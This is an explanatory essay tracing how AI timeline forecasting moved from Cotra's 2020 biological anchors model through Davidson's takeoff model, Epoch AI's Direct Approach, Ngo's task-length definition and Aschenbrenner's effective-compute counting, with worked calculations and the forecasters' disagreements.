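# How AI timeline forecasting moved from biological compute estimates to measured task length and benchmark trends

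## How the 2020 biological anchors model produced a date

AI timeline forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or effect on the world. Funders of AI safety work use these estimates to decide how much to spend, on what, and how soon. The estimates depend heavily on what forecasters extrapolate, which changed between 2020 and 2026. The best-known forecast in 2020 was based on the computing power of the human brain, while most models that forecasters now publish are based on records of what AI systems can do.

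The earlier forecast is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report she wrote as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from AI. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In economic terms, Cotra took this to mean that the world economy would double about every two and a half years, compared with about every 25 years now. To get a question she could calculate an answer to, she asked in what year one project might be able to afford the computation to train a single model that would have this effect if it were copied and used everywhere.

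Cotra deliberately based the model on computation, which can be measured in units. Many AI researchers would more naturally list what AI could do 50 years ago, 20 years ago and today, and draw a line through the points. Cotra told Daniel Filan in the podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that nobody could agree on the vertical axis of such a chart. She had heard both that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs, so transformative AI was a thousand years away, and that AI had solved vision, hearing and language, so it was a couple of years away.

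Forecasters measure compute in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation by a computer. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a machine or a brain works. These quantities vary so widely that forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten (OOMs). Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A method that trains an equally good model with half the FLOP is as useful as a computer twice as fast. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by these efficiency gains. For example, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP using methods four times as efficient as those of 2020 has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2020 terms.

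### From the brain to a training requirement

Cotra took the brain as proof that a finite amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. To estimate that amount, she relied on a separate investigation by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes a signal roughly once a second. If one signal is equivalent to one to ten FLOP, the brain runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Synapses outnumber neurons about a thousand to one, so processes inside neurons would change this estimate much only if each neuron did more than a thousand times the computation of a synapse. Many people find the argument too simple and suspect that the brain does further computation elsewhere. Carlsmith examined the candidates and thought most of them implausible.

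A neural network of 2020 might use computation more or less efficiently than a brain does. Cotra compared other human designs with their natural counterparts, such as cameras with eyes, and concluded that human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse. But a transformative model would not have to do everything a person can, and she thought this reduced the computation needed by about one order of magnitude. Her central estimate was a model that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times the brain's speed.

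Forecasters in the 1990s asked when a computer as powerful as a brain would be affordable, and their dates for human-level AI tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had left out a larger expense, which was training the program that such a computer would run. Biology offers no single figure for how much computation training requires, so she made six estimates.

Cotra's lifetime hypothesis starts from the computation a human brain performs while growing up. A brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra raised this by a factor of 1,000, partly because AI systems need much more experience than people do. OpenAI, for example, trained its language model GPT-3 on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading. The evolution hypothesis instead counts the computation performed by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed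 that 10²¹ animals were alive at any moment over 10¹⁶ seconds, with an average brain running at 10⁴ FLOP/s, about the level of a nematode worm. That gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The remaining four hypotheses are based on how much data it would take to train the model that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That depends on the model's number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training. The genome hypothesis assumes as many parameters as there are bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. The three neural-network hypotheses assume the usual ratio of parameters to computation for neural networks, which gives around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. These three differ only in how long the model must act before it gets useful feedback.

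| Hypothesis | What sets the requirement | Median training FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes; feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
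| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis requires | – | 10% |

The medians are Cotra's, and the weights come from *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. Summaries differ on whether the short horizon received 15% and the long one 20%, or the reverse, but the weights of the neural-network hypotheses add up to 65% either way.

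Cotra told Filan that the weighting was the most subjective part of the exercise, and nearly all the criticism she received was about it. She gave the lifetime hypothesis little weight because it implied that transformative AI was already cheap. DeepMind had used about 10²³ FLOP, costing some $1 million, to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. If a transformative model cost that little, she reasoned, some company would have trained one. She therefore gave roughly zero probability to any requirement below 10²³ FLOP and discounted everything up to 10²⁷. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability and raised its median from 10²⁷ to the 10²⁸ in the table. People who expected transformative AI within about five years objected that she had too much faith in markets and had nearly ruled out their view in advance.

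### Horizon length

Under the neural-network hypotheses, the training requirement is a product:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does per subjective second, which is the time it takes to handle as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points that a model of that size needs. Cotra estimated it from scaling laws, the patterns researchers had found in how data needs grow with model size. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience that goes into one data point. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes its definition as how much data a model must process before one can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. It differs from the "time horizon" that the testing organisation METR introduced in 2025, which describes the tasks a finished system can complete.

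Cotra's example was a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. People need hours to get good at a new game, so she assumed that each attempt lasts one hour and that the model gets feedback on how well it has learned only at the end. H is then 3,600 seconds. She pictured a model between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, such a model needs about 65 billion data points. Multiplying the data points by H and by the FLOP per subjective second gives roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at her 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Training the same model on the same number of data points would cost about $65,000 with feedback every second and around $2 trillion with feedback once a year.

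The horizon length, H, was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, and she considered everything from one second to several years plausible. The argument for long horizons starts with how slowly neural networks learn. AlphaStar played StarCraft for 400,000 subjective years, while a professional player trains for a few. A model that took over large parts of the economy or of science would keep facing problems absent from its training data, so Cotra expected it to need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. No hand-written training method came close to that, so developers might have to train the model to learn efficiently, which researchers call meta-learning. Animals evolved this skill over generations that each lasted months or years, and a similar horizon seemed to her the natural default.

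There were also good reasons to expect a much shorter horizon. A human supervisor can often recognise a good first step without waiting for the final result. People reach long-range decisions through short steps of reasoning, which a model could learn. Skills from short tasks may also carry over to long ones. For example, OpenAI's system for the game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes but beat human players in matches lasting about twenty minutes.

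Most real training would mix short and long tasks, but the effective horizon would still be uncertain. Cotra tried a simple model in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of the remainder goes to the next one, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and more than four years if it is 20%.

### When the compute becomes affordable

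Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's heads, estimated in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that training a brain-scale model on tasks that take days to months would cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. For anyone to afford such a run, the price had to fall and budgets had to rise.

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after falling by a factor of a million. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this amount would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed for training every two to three years, with a limit on the total reduction that differed between hypotheses.

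Cotra said the algorithmic estimate was the weakest of the three. It relied on an OpenAI study which found that the compute needed for a fixed score in image recognition had fallen 44-fold since 2012, halving about every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow test like that one, but they had no transformative model to optimize. She told Filan she had "basically nothing to go on" for the ceilings.

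With a requirement and a growth rate in hand, the date follows from one line of arithmetic:

years = log(requirement / effective compute today) / log(yearly growth factor)

Take the medium-horizon hypothesis, which needs 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and let "today" be 2025. Five years of falling prices turn 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar into 4 × 10¹⁷, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithmic progress halves the requirement every 2.5 years, methods have also become four times as efficient, and the budget buys 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. The requirement is about 19 million times larger than that. Each year cheaper hardware contributes a factor of 1.32, better algorithms another 1.32 and larger budgets 1.41, which together make 2.46. So:

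years = log(19,000,000) / log(2.46) = 7.27 / 0.391 ≈ 18.6

That points to about 2044. In the interview with Filan, Cotra described budgets doubling every two and a half years, which would move the date to 2045.

The date depends on the logarithm of the compute requirement, so a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by only about two and a half years. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's compute shifts it nearly twice as far, because a bigger model also needs more data. The date is more sensitive to the growth rate. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, the same 19-million-fold gap would close in a little over seven years.

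Cotra's full calculation replaces the single requirement with a probability distribution, a weighted mixture of all the hypotheses that spans about 22 orders of magnitude. For each year, she estimated how much effective compute the largest project could afford and calculated the share of the distribution below that amount. According to Epoch AI, this gave a probability of about 8% that the requirement would be met before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision.

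These are probabilities that somebody can pay for the training run, which Cotra used as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI. She noted that they could be too high in the near term, when the compute might be affordable but suitable training data or regulatory permission might be missing. They could be too low over several decades, because researchers would probably find a cheaper route than scaling up the methods of 2020. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, valued the model more for the limits it put on the date than for the date itself. By 2026 even sympathetic readers had given up the headline figure. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom but judges a date around the 2050s no longer plausible.

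### The 2022 revision

Cotra moved her median from 2050 to about 2040 in August 2022, about two years later. She now gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15% in her earlier forecast) and 60% by 2050.

Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, starting with a lower bar for what AI would need to do. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost any task a remote worker can, particularly scientific research. She now thought automating most machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, because AI that speeds up AI development would soon produce systems that automate the rest. Second, this lower bar made short horizons more likely. A system can write useful code for AI research without learning unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person, so meta-learning might not be necessary. She also added a hypothesis for simply scaling up language models to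 about the size of a brain, with a horizon near one second.

Further down the list, she noted that deep learning had kept improving with scale and that scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, which by the formula above makes the date about two and a half years earlier. Companies had been slower to turn language models into products than she expected, which she counted as a reason for a later date.

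Cotra reported little new evidence on whether developers could cheaply train a model to master long, unfamiliar tasks. Much of the ten-year shift came from a change in her view of what developers would have to build, which no measurement had required.

### Which inputs anyone could check

Public evidence exists for all three affordability trends. Chips have prices, companies disclose or leak their training budgets, and researchers can rerun an old benchmark with new methods. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's figures for hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency with forecasts by superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, in the XPT forecasting tournament. For one question, they forecast the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing power at the end of 2024, four years after Cotra's report.

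The brain estimate had no such deadline, and a decade of AI results might leave it unchanged. Cotra told Filan that, apart from some progress in neuroscience, a forecaster could have made the same argument at any time since about 1950. The evolution hypothesis was even harder to test. Only training a transformative model would show which of the six requirements was closest to the truth.

Horizon length could be tested experimentally, but nobody had studied it directly when Cotra spoke to Filan in 2021. She suggested training a model on a puzzle game in which a good player needs an hour to solve each level and gets no score until then. With enough levels, a developer could see whether training took as much compute as an hour-long horizon implied or far less. If it took far less, she would have moved weight toward the short-horizon hypothesis, which in the formula above brings the date forward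 from about 2044 to about 2035.

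## 2023: replacing the brain estimate with measurements

Cotra's 2020 model left out the possibility that AI would help to build better AI. It assumed that hardware, algorithms and budgets would grow along fixed trends until somebody could afford the training run. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, modelled AI changing those trends. He kept a compute requirement, but his changes moved the median date from about 2053 to 2043.

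### AI that speeds up AI research

Davidson's milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional. In his longer *Takeoff speeds report*, "readily" means that organisations could profitably use AI for the task within a year if they made it a priority. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020.

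Davidson's median requirement for AGI is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, between Cotra's medium-horizon and long-horizon medians. He guessed that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times less, or about 10³² FLOP, and he interpolated between the two. In his model, as effective compute grows through this range, AI takes over more of the work of improving chips and algorithms.

Growth then speeds up for two reasons. Companies spend more on research as AGI approaches, and Davidson used standard economic growth models to estimate how much this speeds up progress. AI also does part of the research itself. Forecasters use "uplift" to mean the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work. If AI does a fifth of the tasks in AI research, researchers can put a quarter more time into the rest, and Davidson guessed an uplift of about 1.3. If AI research is easier to automate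 than the rest of the economy, AI could be doing 40% of it by the same date, for an uplift of about 1.8.

Davidson expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year across this 10,000-fold gap, and possibly a hundredfold. Closing the gap would take 5.7 years at fivefold growth and two years at hundredfold growth. He gave even odds that it would take less than three years.

The size of the gap was a guess, and some evidence suggested a small gap while other evidence suggested a large one. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, which under the scaling laws of the time corresponds to only ten times more training compute. But language models looked likely to need about 10,000 times more compute for some benchmarks than for others, and the tasks in a whole economy vary more than benchmarks do. If the compute required for AGI is held fixed, a smaller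 gap means AGI arrives later, because useful AI assistants arrive later and have less time to help develop it.

Davidson acknowledged that nobody could straightforwardly measure the share of cognitive tasks AI can perform. He doubted that the AI of early 2023 could readily automate even 1% of them, because its economic impact was below $100 billion a year. His model gave a better account than Cotra's of how progress might accelerate, but its starting point and target were no easier to observe.

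### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), Barnett and Besiroglu of Epoch AI objected that biological anchors forecast only human-level AI. The method predicts no earlier milestones, so nobody can check it against events. They proposed deriving the compute requirement from how well language models predict text, which they called the Direct Approach.

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Its loss is its average error on these predictions. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the loss falls in a regular way as models grow and train on more text:

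L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants the researchers estimated from their experiments. E is the error that would remain for a model of any size, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The loss approaches E but never reaches it, so a perfect imitation of human writing would take infinite compute. Barnett and Besiroglu asked how close to E a model's loss would need to be.

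The remaining error, L − E, measures how much the model's text differs statistically from human text. Imagine a judge who reads a text token by token and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. Each token supplies a little evidence, equal on average to the remaining error. The better the model, the more text the judge needs:

k ≈ s × c / (L − E)

Here k is the number of tokens the judge has to read, and c is the amount of evidence needed, which is about 1.8 for 90% confidence. The slowdown factor, s, is how many times more text a human expert needs than an ideal judge who knows the exact probability of every token under both hypotheses.

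DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, has a remaining error of a little over 0.2. An ideal judge could tell its writing from a human's after about eight tokens. Epoch AI used a median slowdown factor of 53 for human experts, who would therefore need about 420 tokens, or roughly 300 words.

If the expert must be unable to tell the difference even after reading a whole scientific paper of about 5,600 tokens, the remaining error has to be about 13 times smaller than Chinchilla's. With the DeepMind constants, the remaining error shrinks only as the 0.15 power of training compute, so the training run must be about 20 million times larger, or roughly 10³¹ FLOP.

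Barnett and Besiroglu treated this kind of figure as an upper bound. They argued that if an expert cannot distinguish a model's work from a scientist's, the model must be at least as competent as the scientist. But a model could be that competent without its work resembling a scientist's, just as a Go program can play brilliantly in a way no person would. Developers might therefore be able to build an equally useful system with less compute.

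The small exponent makes the bound very sensitive to its inputs. If the text has to be ten times longer, the compute requirement rises about three-million-fold. Epoch AI's 80% range for the necessary length ran from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. That range alone spreads the compute requirement over 13 orders of magnitude. Adding the uncertainty about human judges makes the spread about as wide as the one Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised in Cotra's work, which covered 20 orders of magnitude.

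Epoch AI adjusted its distribution of compute requirements in two ways before converting it to dates. It reduced the probability of requirements near or below 10²⁵ FLOP, because training runs of that size had not produced transformative AI. It also shifted the distribution downward, because the method gives an upper bound. A bound of 10³⁵ FLOP, for example, became a requirement of about 10³². Epoch AI then combined the requirements with trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithms, much as Cotra had. The median date was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 10% chance of a date after 2084 or never. Epoch AI presented these as the results of extrapolation, not as its researchers' overall view. It did not derive the size of the downward shift from a measurement, and at the growth rate in Cotra's model, that shift makes the date seven or eight years earlier.

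### Objections to the Direct Approach

The method assumes that a model which writes like an expert is as competent as one. A reader of Barnett's plainer account of it, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023), objected that important papers go beyond everything already published, so a model could imitate the existing literature well and still only rehash what scientists already know. Barnett accepted most of this reader's criticisms but did not think them devastating, since his aim was to improve on biological anchors.

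The scaling law also has to hold far beyond the training runs used to fit it. In *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere (2023) expected most of the uncertainty to come from this assumption. He noted that a formula with so many adjustable constants can fit past data too easily, though he had no strong opinion on whether this one did. The DeepMind researchers fitted their law to internet text, and the loss on scientific papers may fall at a different rate.

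Sempere also objected to the statistics. The slowdown factor implies that human judges always move toward the right answer, only more slowly than an ideal judge. He thought judges who knew they were slow could correct for it, and that real judges would sometimes read evidence as pointing the wrong way. The formula for k assumes that a judge stops just as the evidence reaches the required level. But a model's output might be nearly perfect except for a rare giveaway, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures, and a single giveaway would push the evidence far past that level. Barnett and Besiroglu also treated language as ergodic, meaning that a long enough sample has the same statistics as the language as a whole. Sempere wondered whether this is true of texts that contain new discoveries.

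He considered most of these approximations reasonable. The choice of text length matters much more, and Barnett and Besiroglu called it possibly the largest uncertainty. They used the length of a scientific paper, but a paper of 5,600 tokens may report years of work.

Unlike the brain estimate, parts of the Direct Approach could be tested quickly. Researchers could measure the slowdown factor by asking volunteers to reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who had written it, then comparing the volunteers with an ideal judge. Forecasters could also apply the method to chess or Go and compare its estimate with the compute that developers had needed. Barnett and Besiroglu had run neither test when they published, and Barnett thought the approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI.

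His central estimate for the requirement was between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* had put Davidson's model online with adjustable inputs, so a reader of Barnett's post entered both figures and got dates of 2029 and 2044. When the reader also doubled the assumed returns to software research, the dates moved to 2027 and 2033, and the gap between them shrank from 15 years to six. The speed at which AI improves AI research now mattered at least as much as the compute requirement.

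### Defining AI by the length of a task

Cotra had rejected extrapolating from AI's abilities because nobody could agree on how to measure them. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, suggested a measure in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). Under his definition, a "t-AGI" does better than the majority of experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert has time t to finish a task, however long the system itself takes.

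| Time the expert has | Examples of what the AI must do better |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answer trivia questions, recognise objects in images |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short passage, look up facts |
| 1 hour | Sit exams, write short articles, diagnose patients |
| 1 day | Develop new apps, review scientific papers, negotiate business deals |
| 1 month | Found a startup, write large software applications, make scientific discoveries |
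| 1 year | Almost everything |

Ngo judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years from being 1-hour AGIs. He gave several reasons to expect longer tasks to be harder. A language model drifts further from its training data the longer it works. Training on long tasks takes more compute, as Cotra had argued, and also more calendar time, so developers can collect fewer examples.

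He also made predictions for the end of 2025, each with more than 50% confidence. AI would beat any human at any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. It would design, write and distribute whole apps on its own, though not the most complex ones. It would also review papers better than most peer reviewers and write publishable 50,000-word books. The best humans would still be better at writing novels, making scientific breakthroughs and reliably pursuing a plan over several days.

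Ngo was asked when AI would manage plans of several days. He guessed that t was growing tenfold every 1.5 years, which is a doubling about every five and a half months. With t at one second in 2023, that rate put such plans six or seven years away. He called the rate a very rough estimate and said he could be persuaded to halve or double it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, replied that the growth would accelerate. He expected that once AI could do nearly all 2,000-second tasks, it would automate large parts of AI research, which would bring 10,000-second tasks within a year. He also thought that a system good at half-hour tasks would need little extra training to handle much longer ones. The two men's projections for 2025 were 25 and 100 seconds. Kokotajlo admitted that their forecasts would not diverge strongly until it was nearly too late for the difference to be useful.

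The researcher Steven Byrnes doubted that AI ability should be measured by how long tasks take people. A person might need a month to summarise a 10,000-page book or to design a new kind of laser sensor. Byrnes thought language models could soon do the first but would never do the second without new algorithms, because the engineer spends the month building up concepts that aren't on the internet. Ngo replied that a really good summary of such a book also requires a month of building up concepts. He claimed that AI would become able to do different one-month tasks closer together in time than people would otherwise expect, though not necessarily all at once.

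The only way to settle their disagreement was to give AI systems many tasks with known human completion times and see whether the systems failed more often on tasks that take people longer. Ngo's proposal did not include such a set of tasks. METR published one in 2025, but it used a narrower definition than Ngo's, one that does not require AI to beat experts across most kinds of work.

### The November 2023 dialogue

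By late 2023, informed forecasters still disagreed by decades. *AI Timelines* records a three-hour written debate over when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo, by then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years, Cotra gave 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave 40.

Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from the compute-based approach, particularly Davidson's version. Kokotajlo's estimate of the training requirement was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's, partly because he thought long-horizon training could be a small addition to short-horizon training. He suggested 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment, plus at most 100 million tasks of a million seconds each. If one short example takes about a second, the two parts contain the same amount of experience, so adding the long tasks only doubles the training compute. Under Cotra's medium-horizon hypothesis,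 the longer tasks would have raised it at least several-thousand-fold.

Cotra had largely accepted this view in her 2022 revision, so the remaining dispute about compute was over what could be achieved with existing budgets. AI companies could still scale up quickly by spending more on chips that were already available. Cotra expected training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, after which growth would slow because the industry would have to build new chip factories and data centres. She gave about a 25% chance that AI would be able to replace remote workers before that slowdown, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not.

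Their other disagreements were about how well AI would handle unfamiliar, untidy work. Cotra pointed out that language models were still poor at learning new skills from a few examples and behaved erratically on strange inputs. Useful products had also arrived about two years later than she had expected. She thought larger models or more engineering could overcome each problem, but that together the problems made a four-year timeline unlikely.

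Kokotajlo conceded that he had underestimated practical delays. He added a few years to his forecast for them but would not scale up the whole timeline. He argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a project step by step, but nobody halves the slope of a long-running trend in computer chips to allow for them. This argument holds only if the trend measures the ability being forecast. In 2023 there was a long, well-documented trend for compute, but not for the ability to do a remote worker's job.

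Erdil's longer median came mostly from doubt about the compute models themselves, not the numbers in them. He said that if he fully accepted such a model, his forecast would roughly agree with Cotra's. But he gave only a 50% chance that Davidson's framework captured most of what mattered. If it did not, he saw no other clear path to AGI and defaulted to much longer timescales. Combining both possibilities, he gave a one-in-three chance that AGI was more than 75 years away.

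Erdil thought that in a typical future, training runs would reach 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP within five to ten years, and AI would be valuable without replacing most workers. He expected such systems to lose coherence over long chains of thought, fail to debug complex code and show poor judgement about which research to pursue. Evidence of transfer, the ability to apply learning in very different situations, would change his mind. For example, he would move substantially toward Cotra's timelines if an AI system trained on other kinds of video games became decent at its first shooting game after an hour of play.

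Cotra also doubted that this kind of transfer would come soon, but she thought AI could transform research without it. Developers could train a system directly on machine-learning engineering until it excelled at that, even if it remained mediocre at much else. This was the largest difference between her forecast and Erdil's, and it was more about the nature of the work than the price of compute.

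Kokotajlo then described a scenario and asked the others how each stage would change their odds of AGI by 2027. The starting odds were 50% for Kokotajlo, 20% for Cotra and 6% for Erdil. By the third quarter of 2025 in the scenario, millions of people treat AI as a co-worker, and researchers at AI companies are said to be twice as productive. If that happened, the odds would rise to 90%, 75% and 30%. All three found the stages too vague for them to agree on whether each had happened.

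Cotra had just begun funding benchmarks of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected AI agents to saturate these benchmarks in two to three years, meaning that the tasks would become too easy to distinguish the best systems. In comments on the dialogue in early 2025, she wrote that the agents were on course to do so in about half that time, and that this was the main reason her timelines had shortened substantially. Erdil reduced his median from 40 years to 30, citing progress in reasoning and AI companies' revenue, while Kokotajlo kept his at 2027.

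Another commenter pointed out that the models tested so far on Cybench, a set of computer-security problems, had failed almost every task that took people more than 40 minutes. But those times came from the fastest professional teams, so an ordinary expert might need hours. Cotra had a reservation too, because she had expected a working assistant that could book flights and restaurants before AI managed hour-long programming tasks, and the programming had come first.

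## 2024: counting orders of magnitude of effective compute

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI until that April, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, popularized a much simpler kind of compute forecast. Aschenbrenner kept the part of Cotra's model that projects how much effective compute developers will have, but replaced its estimate of how much a transformative model needs with an extrapolation from recent progress. He counted the orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-4, counted those he expected developers to add by the end of 2027, and inferred that a similar number of OOMs would bring a similar gain in ability.

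He defined AGI as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He thought robotics might take longer, and that laws and customs could slow adoption in medicine or law. But he expected AI to solve the remaining problems quickly once it could automate AI research.

### The sum

Aschenbrenner used Epoch AI's figures for training compute, which were about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 (2019) and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (released in 2023). He put the increase at 3,000-fold to 10,000-fold, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs, and estimated that better algorithms added another one or two. Two OOMs would match his usual rate of half an OOM a year over four years. The lower figure reflects that GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2, so perhaps only two years of algorithmic progress should be counted.

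He thought physical compute would very likely grow by another two orders of magnitude in the years after GPT-4, in a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. He considered three orders of magnitude plausible, at a cost of $100 billion or more.

| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
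| Effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to agent that works like a remote colleague |

If hardware and algorithms each add half an OOM a year, effective compute grows by four OOMs in four years, one short of the best guess of five. That guess fits better if the count runs from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027, which is nearly five years.

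Aschenbrenner illustrated the gains from added orders of magnitude of effective compute by comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He argued that another step of the same size would probably produce models that outperform people with PhDs.

These figures imply a compute requirement, although Aschenbrenner did not state one. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If GPT-4's methods were 10 to 100 times as efficient as those of 2020, five more OOMs would equal 2 × 10³¹ to 2 × 10³² FLOP with 2020 methods. That range is slightly above Cotra's median for the short-horizon hypothesis and at least a hundred times below her median for the medium horizon. A reader who thinks AI must train on long tasks therefore has reason to expect a later date than 2027.

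Aschenbrenner also argued that forecasters should spread their uncertainty over OOMs rather than years. He expected developers to add more than ten OOMs in the 2020s and to progress several times more slowly after the early 2030s. By then a cluster might cost up to $1 trillion, chipmakers would have finished specialising their chips for AI, and most of the best scientists and engineers would already work in the field. If a forecaster has no idea which OOM will be enough for AGI, most of the probability falls in the years when OOMs accumulate fastest. He thought that if AGI did not arrive within five to ten years, it might be a long way off.

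### Unhobbling

The last row of the table, "unhobbling", has no numbers. It is Aschenbrenner's term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. For example, language models once had to answer a maths problem with the first thing they produced. Prompting them to write out intermediate steps improved their performance on maths and reasoning problems as much as a more than tenfold increase in effective compute would have.

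He listed several other gains. Human raters liked a small model trained on human feedback as much as one without that training that was over 100 times larger. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the real software-engineering problems in SWE-Bench, while Devin, an agent that wraps a model in software to help it plan and act, solved 14–23%. METR found that the same underlying GPT-4 went from 5% on METR's agent tasks to 20% with the training it had at release, and to nearly 40% with later training and tools.

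One gain is measured in compute, another in human preferences, and the others in percentages on different tests. Even the gains measured in compute depend on the task, since written reasoning helps much more with algebra than with remembering a capital city. Aschenbrenner judged that unhobbling was worth at least roughly as much as the growth in compute or algorithms, but he did not include it in his total. Two forecasters who agree on every measured rate can therefore still disagree by several OOMs.

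He tried one conversion, from thinking time to training compute. GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, which he compared to a few minutes of a person's thought at 100 tokens a minute. Several months of thought would take millions of tokens, or four OOMs more. In a 2021 experiment with the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs of extra compute during play had replaced one OOM of training compute. At that rate, four OOMs of thinking would be worth about three OOMs of training, which he compared to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, and he had no similar measurement for engineering work.

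### How fast training compute grows

Physical compute is the best documented of the three. In May 2024, Epoch AI updated its estimate and found that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For models that ranked among the ten largest when they were released, growth slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. The largest language models had grown fivefold a year since mid-2020. Epoch AI summarised these trends as four- to fivefold growth a year, or 0.6 to 0.7 OOMs a year. That is slightly faster than Aschenbrenner assumed and more than twice the rate in Cotra's 2020 model.

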